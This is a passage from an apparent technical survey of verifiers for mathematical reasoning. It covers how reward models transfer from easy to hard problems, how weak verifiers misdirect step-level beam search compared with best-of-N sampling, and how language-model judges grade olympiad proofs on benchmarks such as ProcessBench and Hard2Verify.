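| 7 billion | Interview | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 44% |
| 7 billion | Competition | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 34 billion | Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| 34 billion | Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |
| 34 billion | Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |

The verifiers recovered about as much of the gap on the 300 interview problems as on the introductory ones, or more. This is good evidence that they transfer to moderately harder problems, because correct programs were scarcer there, which should have made selection harder. In each competition row, the gap is only six problems, which is too small to support a conclusion either way.

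Sun and colleagues also trained solvers using the easy-trained verifiers as a reward, with mixed results. With one training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of about seven problems. With a different algorithm and training set, it fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. Selection transferred best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability, the subject of the ball problem.

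None of these problems reaches olympiad level. Some level 5 problems are hard, but the robot problem needs only a unit conversion. Sun and colleagues were motivated by problems that people can't yet solve, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and moving up two levels of MATH is a very small step toward those.

### Finding errors in olympiad solutions

ProcessBench covers a much wider range of difficulty. The table gives F1 scores for verifiers that Zheng and colleagues tested. They trained the PRM800K model themselves, and the others were all released in 2024 or earlier. The last four are general language models that they asked to find the first error.

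| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B, completion labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork 7B, process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, human PRM800K labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
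| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

A shortage of correct solutions can't explain these declines, because F1 combines two accuracies that are calculated separately, one for flawed solutions and one for correct ones.

Distance from the training data isn't the whole explanation either. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct weren't specially trained as verifiers on easy problems, yet both lost about a third of their score between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. The verifier trained on human labels lost only slightly more, 35%. Harder solutions are apparently harder for nearly everyone to check, including the human experts. The Skywork verifier lost 70%, which suggests a much more specific failure to generalise, while o1-mini lost only 12%.

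The human-labelled verifier also did better on GSM8K, which is easier but absent from PRM800K, than on MATH, which is harder but included. ProcessBench takes its MATH problems from that dataset's test set, and Lightman and colleagues had put 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into PRM800K's training data. Unless Zheng and colleagues removed the overlap, the verifier had already seen most of these questions, with solutions from a different solver. Its MATH score would then mostly reflect step shift, and the further 12-point fall on OlympiadBench would come from the questions also being new and harder.

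Still, F1 does not measure ranking. Zheng and colleagues converted Skywork's step scores into verdicts using the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K. If Skywork scored every olympiad solution lower than comparable GSM8K solutions, that threshold would reject sound and flawed solutions alike and F1 would drop sharply, but best-of-N could still choose the same candidate. Skywork's low F1 scores therefore show that verdicts based on the GSM8K threshold are unreliable on harder problems, but they are weaker evidence that its rankings fail.

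### Long reasoning in fourteen subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared outcome and process reward models, testing a version of each that gives a score directly and one that writes out a check first. In mathematics, where they trained on PRM800K, they found the usual pattern. Process reward models beat outcome reward models among the direct scorers, and the models that wrote out checks beat both.

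The pattern changed when the reward models were trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law and medicine. Scoring steps directly was no better than scoring outcomes directly. Written checks of each step did poorly, while written checks of the whole solution gave consistent gains in every subject.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to length. They show that the risk of error grows as a process reward model combines more step scores, and their measurements support this. Long solutions also often include a mistake that the solver later notices and corrects. Suppose a correct solution has nine steps that score 0.95 and one abandoned step that scores 0.05. A selector that uses the lowest step score gives it 0.05 and prefers a wrong solution whose worst step scores 0.6. Newer reasoning models often correct themselves, so a rule that stops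 at the first mistake works poorly for them.

This experiment doesn't test easy-to-hard transfer, because the verifiers trained on all 14 subjects. The labels also changed, since people labelled the steps in PRM800K but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled those for MMLU-Pro. Lee and colleagues give label noise as their other explanation. The results are a good reason to doubt that step scores are always better, but they don't show how much worse a verifier gets when only the difficulty changes.

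### A verifier's judgements on four contests

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues reported in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (March 2026) that a verifier's judgements follow correctness less closely on harder contests. They used CompassVerifier-3B to judge solutions by 11 model configurations to 30 problems from each contest. They then ranked the configurations by these judgements, using one attempt per problem, and compared this ranking with one based on true accuracy over 80 attempts.

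Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.813 on AIME 2024, 0.805 on AIME 2025, 0.753 on the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT) and 0.734 on the Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). τ stayed between 0.801 and 0.815 for a ranking that used the true correctness of each single attempt, with a small adjustment for the solver's confidence, so the drop came from the verifier.

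It's much less clear that difficulty caused the drop. Across 20 models, average accuracy was 62% on AIME 2024, 59% on BrUMO, 53% on AIME 2025 and 33% on HMMT, but the verifier did worst on BrUMO, the second-easiest contest. The differences in the verifier's results are also small. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so a fall from 0.813 to 0.734 means about two more pairs are in the wrong order, if we ignore ties.

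Ranking models also differs from ranking solutions. A verifier that gave every solution from one model the same bonus for style could misrank the models and still rank each model's own solutions perfectly. This result is at most weak evidence about best-of-N.

### Do these findings conflict?

The favourable results conflict less with ProcessBench than they seem to, largely because those experiments tested verifiers on steps similar to the ones they were trained on. Lightman and colleagues used the same solver to generate the training and test solutions. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their main solvers on correct steps from PRM800K, so the solvers wrote in much the same style as the verifier's training examples. ProcessBench has solutions from twelve other models, and its olympiad problems are a larger jump in difficulty than two levels of MATH.

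The studies also differ in the labels they used. The largest and best-documented gains came from human step labels, and on ProcessBench the verifier trained on human labels declined about as much as a general language model did. The verifiers that did worst on the olympiad sets were mostly trained on automatic labels. Automatic labels can still allow some transfer, since Sun and colleagues also found gains on levels 4 and 5 with reward models trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

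A better base model isn't enough to fix this. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, trained from a Qwen base on Math-Shepherd data, did much better than the original Math-Shepherd verifier on GSM8K but much worse on Omni-MATH. Llemma was a fairly weak base model even in 2024, but it was good enough for the small increase in difficulty from level 3 to level 5.

A verifier's accuracy also depends on what is measured. Sun and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter verifiers on balanced sets of right and wrong examples. The process reward model correctly classified 80.4% of steps but only 63.5% of final outcomes, whereas the outcome reward model correctly classified 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of outcomes. A verifier can therefore improve a weighted vote but be poor at locating errors, or locate errors well without improving the vote.

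When correct solutions are scarce, several of the most natural comparisons become hard to interpret. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model did much worse on competition questions than on AP Calculus. But majority vote fell even further, so the solver was producing fewer correct solutions, and the drop alone doesn't show whether the verifier ranked solutions less accurately. Any drop in best-of-N accuracy from one MATH level to the next is ambiguous for the same reason. A verifier's lead over majority vote is also an unreliable measure of ranking, because it depends on how often the vote is right.

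ProcessBench avoids this issue, as do comparisons between one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. In Guan and Du's tournaments, a prompted judge was only slightly worse at such comparisons on HMMT than on AIME. That decline is much smaller than most of those on ProcessBench, but the judge was a newer general model, not a reward model trained on easier problems.

There is strong evidence that reward models detect errors less well on olympiad problems, but the size of the loss in ranking remains uncertain because none of the studies here includes the experiment needed to measure it. That experiment would train two reward models with the same base and the same kind of labels, one on MATH and one on olympiad problems, and have both rank the same olympiad candidates. The difference in their within-problem AUROC would be the loss due to question shift. Repeating the test with candidates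 from a second solver would add the effect of step shift.

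## How a weak verifier misdirects step-by-step search

In step-by-step search, a verifier's scores decide which partial solutions the solver continues, so its errors can worsen the candidate pool as well as the final choice.

### Beam search

The most common method is *step-level beam search*:

1. Sample K first steps.
2. Have the verifier score each of them.
3. Keep the b partial solutions with the highest scores (the *beam*) and discard the rest.
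4. Sample K/b next steps for each partial solution in the beam, which makes K candidates again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all b solutions are finished.

A selector then chooses among the b finished solutions.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the solver gets each step right half the time, and it can't recover from a wrong one. One attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so eight independent attempts give 0.8% coverage. Beam search with K = 8 and b = 1 uses about as much compute. At each step, at least one of the eight candidates is right 99.6% of the time, so with a perfect verifier the search succeeds 96% of the time.

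An imperfect verifier has to choose well at each of ten steps. If it picks a right step 90% of the time when there is one, the search succeeds 34% of the time, and at 70% it succeeds only 3% of the time. Both figures beat eight independent attempts. But adding candidates can't raise success above 35% and 3% respectively unless it also makes the verifier's choices more reliable, whereas 1,000 independent attempts give a coverage of 62%. A larger b makes the search safer, but the search can't recover once the verifier has discarded every path that could have succeeded. Independent attempts don't have this problem because one failure has no effect on the others.

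Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, give an example from MATH in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the solver and Math-Shepherd's process reward model, the verifier, scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. They also prove that if every step carries the same risk of such a misranking, and each misranking lowers the probability of success by at least a fixed amount, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. The loss can't grow indefinitely, since accuracy can't fall below zero, but the result explains why long solutions are at greater risk.

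### Search against plain sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested beam search on GSM8K and MATH with two solvers, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two kinds of verifier. One was a value model trained on the solver's own attempts (100 for each MATH problem) to predict the final outcome. The other was a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

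They set K to 8b and compared the coverage of b finished solutions from search with that of b independent attempts, so the results don't depend on how a final answer is chosen. On GSM8K, search with the process model led sampling by more than 20 points at b = 1, but it had fallen behind by b = 16 and was about 5 points behind at b = 32. On MATH, sampling overtook search with the value model at b = 4 and led by about 20 points at b = 32.

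The next table breaks down the MATH-500 results for DeepSeekMath. Each figure is search's coverage minus sampling's coverage, in percentage points. For the last two rows, Yu, Li and Wang trained both the solver and the verifier without problems from the level they tested.

| Problems | Value model, b = 1 | Value model, b = 32 | Process model, b = 1 | Process model, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
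| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Leaving level 5 problems out of training increased the value model's loss at b = 32 by 8.9 points, or about 12 of the 134 level 5 problems in MATH-500. The process model's loss increased by 1.3 points, or about two problems. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the training data included level 5 problems. The 8.9 points may also reflect more than question shift, because the solver was trained without level 5 problems too.

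The process model did worse than the value model at b = 32 on every level. Yu, Li and Wang noticed that the Math-Shepherd data were noisy and lacked labels for some steps, and they suspect that this contributed to the gap.

Comparing equal numbers of finished solutions favors search because it ignores the compute used on discarded steps. With K = 8b, the solver writes eight candidate steps for every one it keeps. The same amount of writing would produce roughly 256 independent attempts instead of 32.

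### Tracing a failure to a step

Classifying failures on a frozen pool doesn't work for search, so Yu, Li and Wang examined every selection step in value-guided searches with b = 8 and K = 64. They had the solver complete each partial solution 16 times on MATH and four times on GSM8K, and called it *valid* if at least one completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failed search to generation if some step had no valid candidates, and to selection if there were valid candidates but the verifier kept none.

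Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures. With DeepSeekMath, the share was 89% on GSM8K, 80% on MATH, 84% on level 4 without level 4 training and 81% on level 5 without level 5 training. The share was barely higher on the unfamiliar levels than on MATH as a whole, but these shares don't measure how often search failed.

The method probably overcounts the verifier's selection failures on hard problems. With 64 candidates and 16 completions each, every step has 1,024 completions, any of which could succeed by luck. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally good and each completion has a 0.2% chance of success. The 8 candidates that the verifier keeps have a 23% chance of at least one success among their 128 completions, and the 56 that it discards have an 83% chance among their 896. In 65% of cases, at least one discarded candidate would have a successful completion and no kept candidate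 would, so the method would record a selection failure even though all the candidates were equally good.

### Bad rankings or too little variety?

Search might also do worse than independent attempts because its finished solutions are too similar. Thirty-two independent attempts start separately, but 32 solutions from a beam search may all descend from one or two first steps. For example, suppose a beam holds eight partial solutions, four of which can still succeed, and the verifier's scores don't distinguish those four from the rest. If steps that continue the same partial solution get similar scores, the next beam may consist entirely of continuations of one of the eight. The search then has a 50% chance of having lost every promising path. Keeping one continuation of each partial solution would have preserved all four, even with the same verifier.

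Yu, Li and Wang did not measure how much variety their searches lost. They favoured non-duplicate steps, but two differently worded steps can still continue the same partial solution. When they held b at 8 and increased K, coverage stayed flat or fell. This result fits either explanation, because a larger K also makes it easier for continuations of one partial solution to fill the beam.

The first step gives better evidence of misranking because its candidates don't follow from earlier steps. As the number of candidates increased, up to 256, the share of problems on which the verifier kept a valid first step rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Choosing at random would have kept this share flat. A fall means the highest-scoring steps were less likely to be valid than those scoring slightly lower, which is also how best-of-N fails in large pools.

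So misranking is real, but nobody knows how much of the 32.8-point loss on level 5 comes from it and how much from lost variety. One could find out by keeping the best continuation of each partial solution in the beam, so that none is dropped and the verifier only chooses between continuations of the same partial solution.

### Relying less on the scores

Yu, Li and Wang tried two simple remedies. One chooses the beam at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). At a temperature τ of 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5. At τ = 10, it is only 1.04 times as likely, so the choice is almost uniform. The other remedy completes each partial solution once, has the same verifier score the result, and mixes that score with the original one, giving the new score a weight of λ.

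The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the share of selection steps at which the search kept a valid candidate. The solver was DeepSeekMath and the verifier was the value model.

| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, τ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random choice, τ = 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
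| Random choice, τ = 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Trial completion, λ = 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Trial completion, λ = 0.75 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Trial completion, λ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Choosing almost uniformly at random beat the verifier's ranking in every column, with the largest margin on the levels missing from training. This is the strongest evidence against the verifier, even if part of the gain comes from restored variety. It is also discouraging as a remedy, because if the scores work best when nearly ignored, beam search amounts to plain sampling that uses more compute.

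The trial completion worked best at λ = 1, which gives no weight to the partial solution's score. It still relies on the same verifier and adds a full completion for every candidate at every step. Yu, Li and Wang measured both remedies on steps collected from ordinary searches, so the reported gains are not increases in the number of problems solved.

Yu, Li and Wang tested a more elaborate remedy in full searches in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025). Their value model gives each partial solution a range of plausible values, which is wider when the solution is unlike the training data. The search samples from these ranges to choose which partial solutions to keep. With Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 16 finished solutions, this raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%, slightly below the 90.8% from plain sampling. With one finished solution, it reached 67.8%, against 75.4% for ordinary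 search. Yu, Li and Wang also report that uncertainty estimates did not help on MATH because the value model was too weak.

Song and colleagues estimate uncertainty by scoring the same step repeatedly with random parts of the verifier switched off. In their example, the wrong step's scores had a variance of 0.032, compared with 0.001 for the correct step. Their search re-evaluates promising but uncertain steps, and it was more accurate than the other search methods they tried on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They also prove that a version of this method makes the loss grow more slowly than the number of steps. The proof assumes that the verifier's errors average to zero across the repeated scorings, so it doesn't cover an error that all the scorings share.

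### Difficulty, budget and the final choice

Search has done better when judged by the accuracy of the answer it returns. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with sampling on MATH, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the solver. They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors, which they suspected came from step shift. They then trained a reward model on their own solver's completions and used weighted voting to choose the final answer for both methods.

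The budget is the number of candidates per step, so a beam search with a budget of 64 generates about as much text as 64 independent attempts. Beam search was clearly better than independent attempts at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often fell behind. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. A variant that looked ahead by up to three steps before scoring did worse at the same budget.

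Snell and colleagues also divided the problems into fifths by the solver's success rate. On the two easiest fifths, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat sampling, and on the hardest fifth neither method made much progress. Choosing the best method for each fifth nearly matched ordinary sampling while using a quarter as many generations, for example 16 instead of 64. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem they used to judge difficulty.

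This looks like the opposite of Yu, Li and Wang's result, in which search lost most on the harder levels. Much of the conflict arises because Yu, Li and Wang measured coverage, while the other study measured the accuracy of returned answers. Search may produce fewer distinct successes and still make selection easier, because a larger share of the solutions in the pool are correct. Coverage is the right measure when a proof checker or a thorough test suite selects the final answer. If the same weak verifier selects it, Yu, Li and Wang's figures overstate what a user loses by searching.

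*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, tested search with a stronger verifier. The solver was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the verifier was the 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels. The study used 23 benchmark datasets, which the abstract calls "problems". Besides beam search, it included *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly extends a promising partial solution, completes it, scores the finished solution and uses that score to update its estimate of every step along the way.

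| Method | Average accuracy, 23 datasets | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025, problems solved of 60 | Tokens written, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 44.7% | 9 | 82 |
| Best-of-8, score of last step | 72.7% | 48.4% | 9 | 82 |
| Best-of-8, product of step scores | 72.0% | 46.7% | 12 | 82 |
| Beam search, b = 4 | 71.9% | 46.1% | 14 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 47.9% | 15 | 894 |
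| Coverage of 8 attempts | 79.8% | 61.9% | 13 | 82 |

On average, neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search scored significantly differently from the strongest best-of-8 rule, although they generated about 2.5 and 11 times as much text, respectively. Monte Carlo tree search had a low average because of one dataset, MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics questions), on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that dataset, the averages would be 73.0% and 72.6%.

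The AIME results are the best evidence for search here. Both forms of search solved more problems than a perfect selector could have solved by choosing among the eight independent attempts, so search found solutions that those attempts missed. But the differences are only a few problems, and changing how best-of-8 combined the step scores was enough to solve three more. With the compute used for Monte Carlo tree search, the solver could also have made almost 90 independent attempts.

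Cinquin and colleagues blame how the verifier scores partial solutions. The correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect verifier would show some decline, because early steps don't settle whether the final answer will be correct. Two other results support their explanation more directly. A search that always followed the best-scoring step was no more accurate with 20 candidates per step than with 6. The scores also tracked correctness less well on the other datasets than on GSM8K and MATH, where the verifier's training problems came from.

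### How wide a beam can be

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on how many candidates a search should consider at each step. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that every score contains random error with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from luck alone. This stays below Δ only while n is at most about

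1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is 16 candidates if Δ is 2.33 times σ, and fewer than three if the two are equal. This limit is cautious because a beam that keeps several candidates loses the correct one only if several wrong ones outscore it, and because a larger pool would normally contain more correct candidates.

In their experiments, 7- and 8-billion-parameter solvers answered 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Beam search with the Math-Shepherd verifier and a beam width of four raised accuracy by 8.9 points for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. When the solver's own confidence replaced the verifier's scores, accuracy stayed flat for Qwen and fell for the other two. This is good evidence that the quality of the scores matters. But the gains are measured against a single attempt, while a beam of four considers 16 candidates at every step. They also tested no beam wider than four, so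 they never observed a limit for the verifier.

Two other favourable results compare models of different sizes. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that beam search brought Qwen2.5-3B to about the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model can outperform a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 with the right strategy, which depends heavily on the solver, the process model and the difficulty of the problem. These results show that test-time compute can replace model size, but they do not show that search uses that compute better than best-of-N does.

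### Search with reasoning models

When a reasoning model can correct itself, a partial solution with a mistake may still lead to a correct answer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search with eight open models on AIME and GPQA. Accuracy dropped sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than two, and levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. These searches ranked partial solutions by the solver's own probabilities, so the results are evidence against that score, not against trained verifiers.

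*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that search guided by the solver's probabilities can need far fewer samples than best-of-N on long solutions, once a filter removes rarely sampled continuations. The proof requires the correct partial solution to be more probable than every wrong one of the same length. The paper also constructs a case where this condition fails and a beam of one discards the best solution at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws. The condition is least likely to hold on hard problems, where the solver's most probable approach is often wrong.

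The way a verifier is trained still matters with newer solvers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares verifiers in beam searches by Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 and questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. A value model trained on outcomes did well, while a process model trained on pseudo-labels for steps did much worse. A new method that combines outcome and step signals beat the value model by 4.9% on both sets when the verifier had 4 billion parameters and the search was at its widest.

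Buvanesh and colleagues tested a gentler search with GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Every 2,048 tokens, the solver scores its own partial solutions in random groups of four and drops the lowest-scoring quarter, whereas Yu, Li and Wang's searches dropped seven of every eight candidates at each step. Even so, only about 10% of the attempts would remain after eight rounds.

With up to 128 starting attempts, this method beat the best competing search by 10 points on LiveCodeBench. On AIME 2024, where the solver was already strong, it only tied with DeepConf, which uses the solver's token probabilities and needs less compute. A small process reward model trained on mathematics did poorly on the programming problems, which Buvanesh and colleagues attribute mainly to the change of subject. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points across three datasets and two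 solvers. Gentler pruning and better scores help, but accuracy still fell short of the coverage of the starting attempts.

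## Language models as judges of olympiad solutions

GPT-OSS-20B scored its own partial solutions in the search by Buvanesh and colleagues, without any training as a verifier. Any general language model can act as a generative verifier, or *judge*, if its prompt contains a problem, a solution and a marking standard. Its verdict can be a single "correct" or "incorrect", a label for each step, the number of the first wrong step, or a mark such as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge needs no step labels for training, so the scarcity of these labels for hard problems does not directly affect it.

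### Checking by solving

Contest solutions can rarely be checked as quickly as a completed Sudoku, and judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. *TMAS* (Wu, Jing et al., 2026) describes a problem about counting the ways to tile a 2 × 4 board with 2 × 1, 2 × 2 and 2 × 4 tiles. The answer is 12, but a solver that assumed the 2 × 1 tiles must stand upright got 6. A judge that made the same assumption would also get 6, so it would accept the wrong solution and reject a correct one.

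To grade a proof, the judge has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones. It can't just compare answers, because two sound proofs of the same statement can have nothing in common. If a solution asserts that X follows from Y without an argument, the judge has to find the missing argument or a counterexample, which may be the hardest part of the problem. A correct final answer doesn't establish that the proof is sound, as the olympiad attempt showed.

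### Judging proofs from recent contests

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They collected 80 problems from recent contests, including the 2025 IMO, the shortlists from which the IMO chooses its problems, and the Putnam, a North American university contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one step-by-step solution per problem, and 200 solutions remained after filtering. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof. The olympiad attempt with the false claim about roots comes from this set.

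Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled the 1,860 steps with the official solutions at hand. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, left out a necessary case or relied on an earlier wrong step. Annotators labelled 58% of the steps correct, but the published accept rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct in every step. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 such solutions out of 72.

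Pandit and colleagues tested 23 judges and six process reward models. In the table, a verifier accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. The last column gives the F1 score for finding the first error, as in ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86% | 94% | 69.7 |
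| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 81% | 91% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 62% | 88% | 80% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 98% | 59% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 97% | 15% | 90% | 32% | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 98% | 20% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98% | 10% | 98% | 16% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87% | 28% | 44% | 82% | 32.5 |

The weak judges fail by accepting nearly every solution. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions but also 132 of the 158 flawed ones, so only 24% of the solutions it accepted were sound, compared with 21% of the whole set. GPT-5 accepted 36 sound solutions and 10 flawed ones, so 78% of the solutions it accepted were sound. This share was high partly because sound solutions were fairly common in the set. If the solver succeeded on only 1% of attempts and the accept rates stayed the same, 12% of the solutions GPT-5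 accepted would be sound.

A judge can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Based on its step labels, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but correctly located the first error in only 107. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 and correctly located the first error in 38. Correct rejections are enough for choosing among solutions, but repairing a solution also requires locating the error.

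The process reward model catches few wrong steps, but it rejects a solution if any step scores below the threshold, so it rejected most of the sound solutions along with the flawed ones. Its rates are consistent with a test on only 100 of the solutions, 18 of them sound, in which case each sound solution would move the acceptance rate for sound solutions by more than five points.

### The gaps that judges miss

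Pandit and colleagues read the checks that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, wrote for several IMO-level problems. The judge repeatedly accepted claims with partial or missing justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials agree at a single point and then treated them as identical. The human annotators marked this step as wrong, since polynomials that agree at one point can have different coefficients.

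Another example comes from the first problem of the 2024 IMO, which asks which real numbers α make the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ⋯ + ⌊nα⌋ a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The answer is the even integers, and the hard part is ruling out every other α. Claude Sonnet 4 split the other numbers into cases but missed one of the cases, and Seed-OSS accepted the step. To notice the missing case, a judge has to work out which cases exist, which is part of solving the problem.

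Two examples from one judge don't establish how common this error is, but the weaker judges' accept rates fit the same pattern. Longer checks help. gpt-oss-120b's F1 over individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. The best form of question depends on the judge. Asking for a label on every step, instead of the number of the first wrong step, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS's from 45.2 to 33.6.

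### Why scores fell from ProcessBench

Verifiers that did well on ProcessBench did much worse on Hard2Verify. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 32.5 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5 and found the first error in only 2 of Hard2Verify's 158 flawed solutions. Easy problems in ProcessBench can't explain the whole difference, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 52.2 on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, and only 16.4 on Hard2Verify.

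Wang and colleagues, who used Hard2Verify in August 2026 to test newer judges, describe its solutions as substantially longer than ProcessBench's. But they average only 9.3 steps, compared with 8.6 to 8.9 for flawed solutions in ProcessBench's two olympiad sets, so most of the extra length must be within the steps, which gives the judge more to check in each one. The benchmarks also differ in other ways. Only about 10% of ProcessBench's questions are open-ended, its solutions come from open Qwen and Llama models instead of the leading models of 2025, and its annotators did not have to label every step. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

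A change of prompt probably accounts for much of the apparent drop from the original scores to the later ones. Wang and colleagues used their own, more elaborate prompt and measured a step F1 of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 in the original test. gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the original prompt but between 65 and 70 in four runs with the new one. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original prompt, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8.

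These models are no longer the newest, so their scores are weak evidence of how well judges perform in late 2026. The scores do show that a model that solves problems well can still be a lenient judge. Opus 4.6 missed 37.5% of the wrong steps, although 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

### Harder problems and better solvers

Hard2Verify's problems are all difficult and its solvers all strong, so it can't separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of solver strength. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each judge solutions by all 15. The 2,347 mathematics problems ranged from GSM8K to OlympiadBench and AIME, and the study also included knowledge and language-reasoning questions. They defined a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average solve rate and labelled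 solutions by their final answers.

On harder problems, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. This pattern would be expected if judges check solutions by solving the problems themselves, because a judge that gets the wrong answer will reject a correct solution. To support this explanation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for errors in GPT-4o's checks. It found mistakes in GPT-4o's own working in 39.1% of the checks that rejected correct solutions to hard problems.

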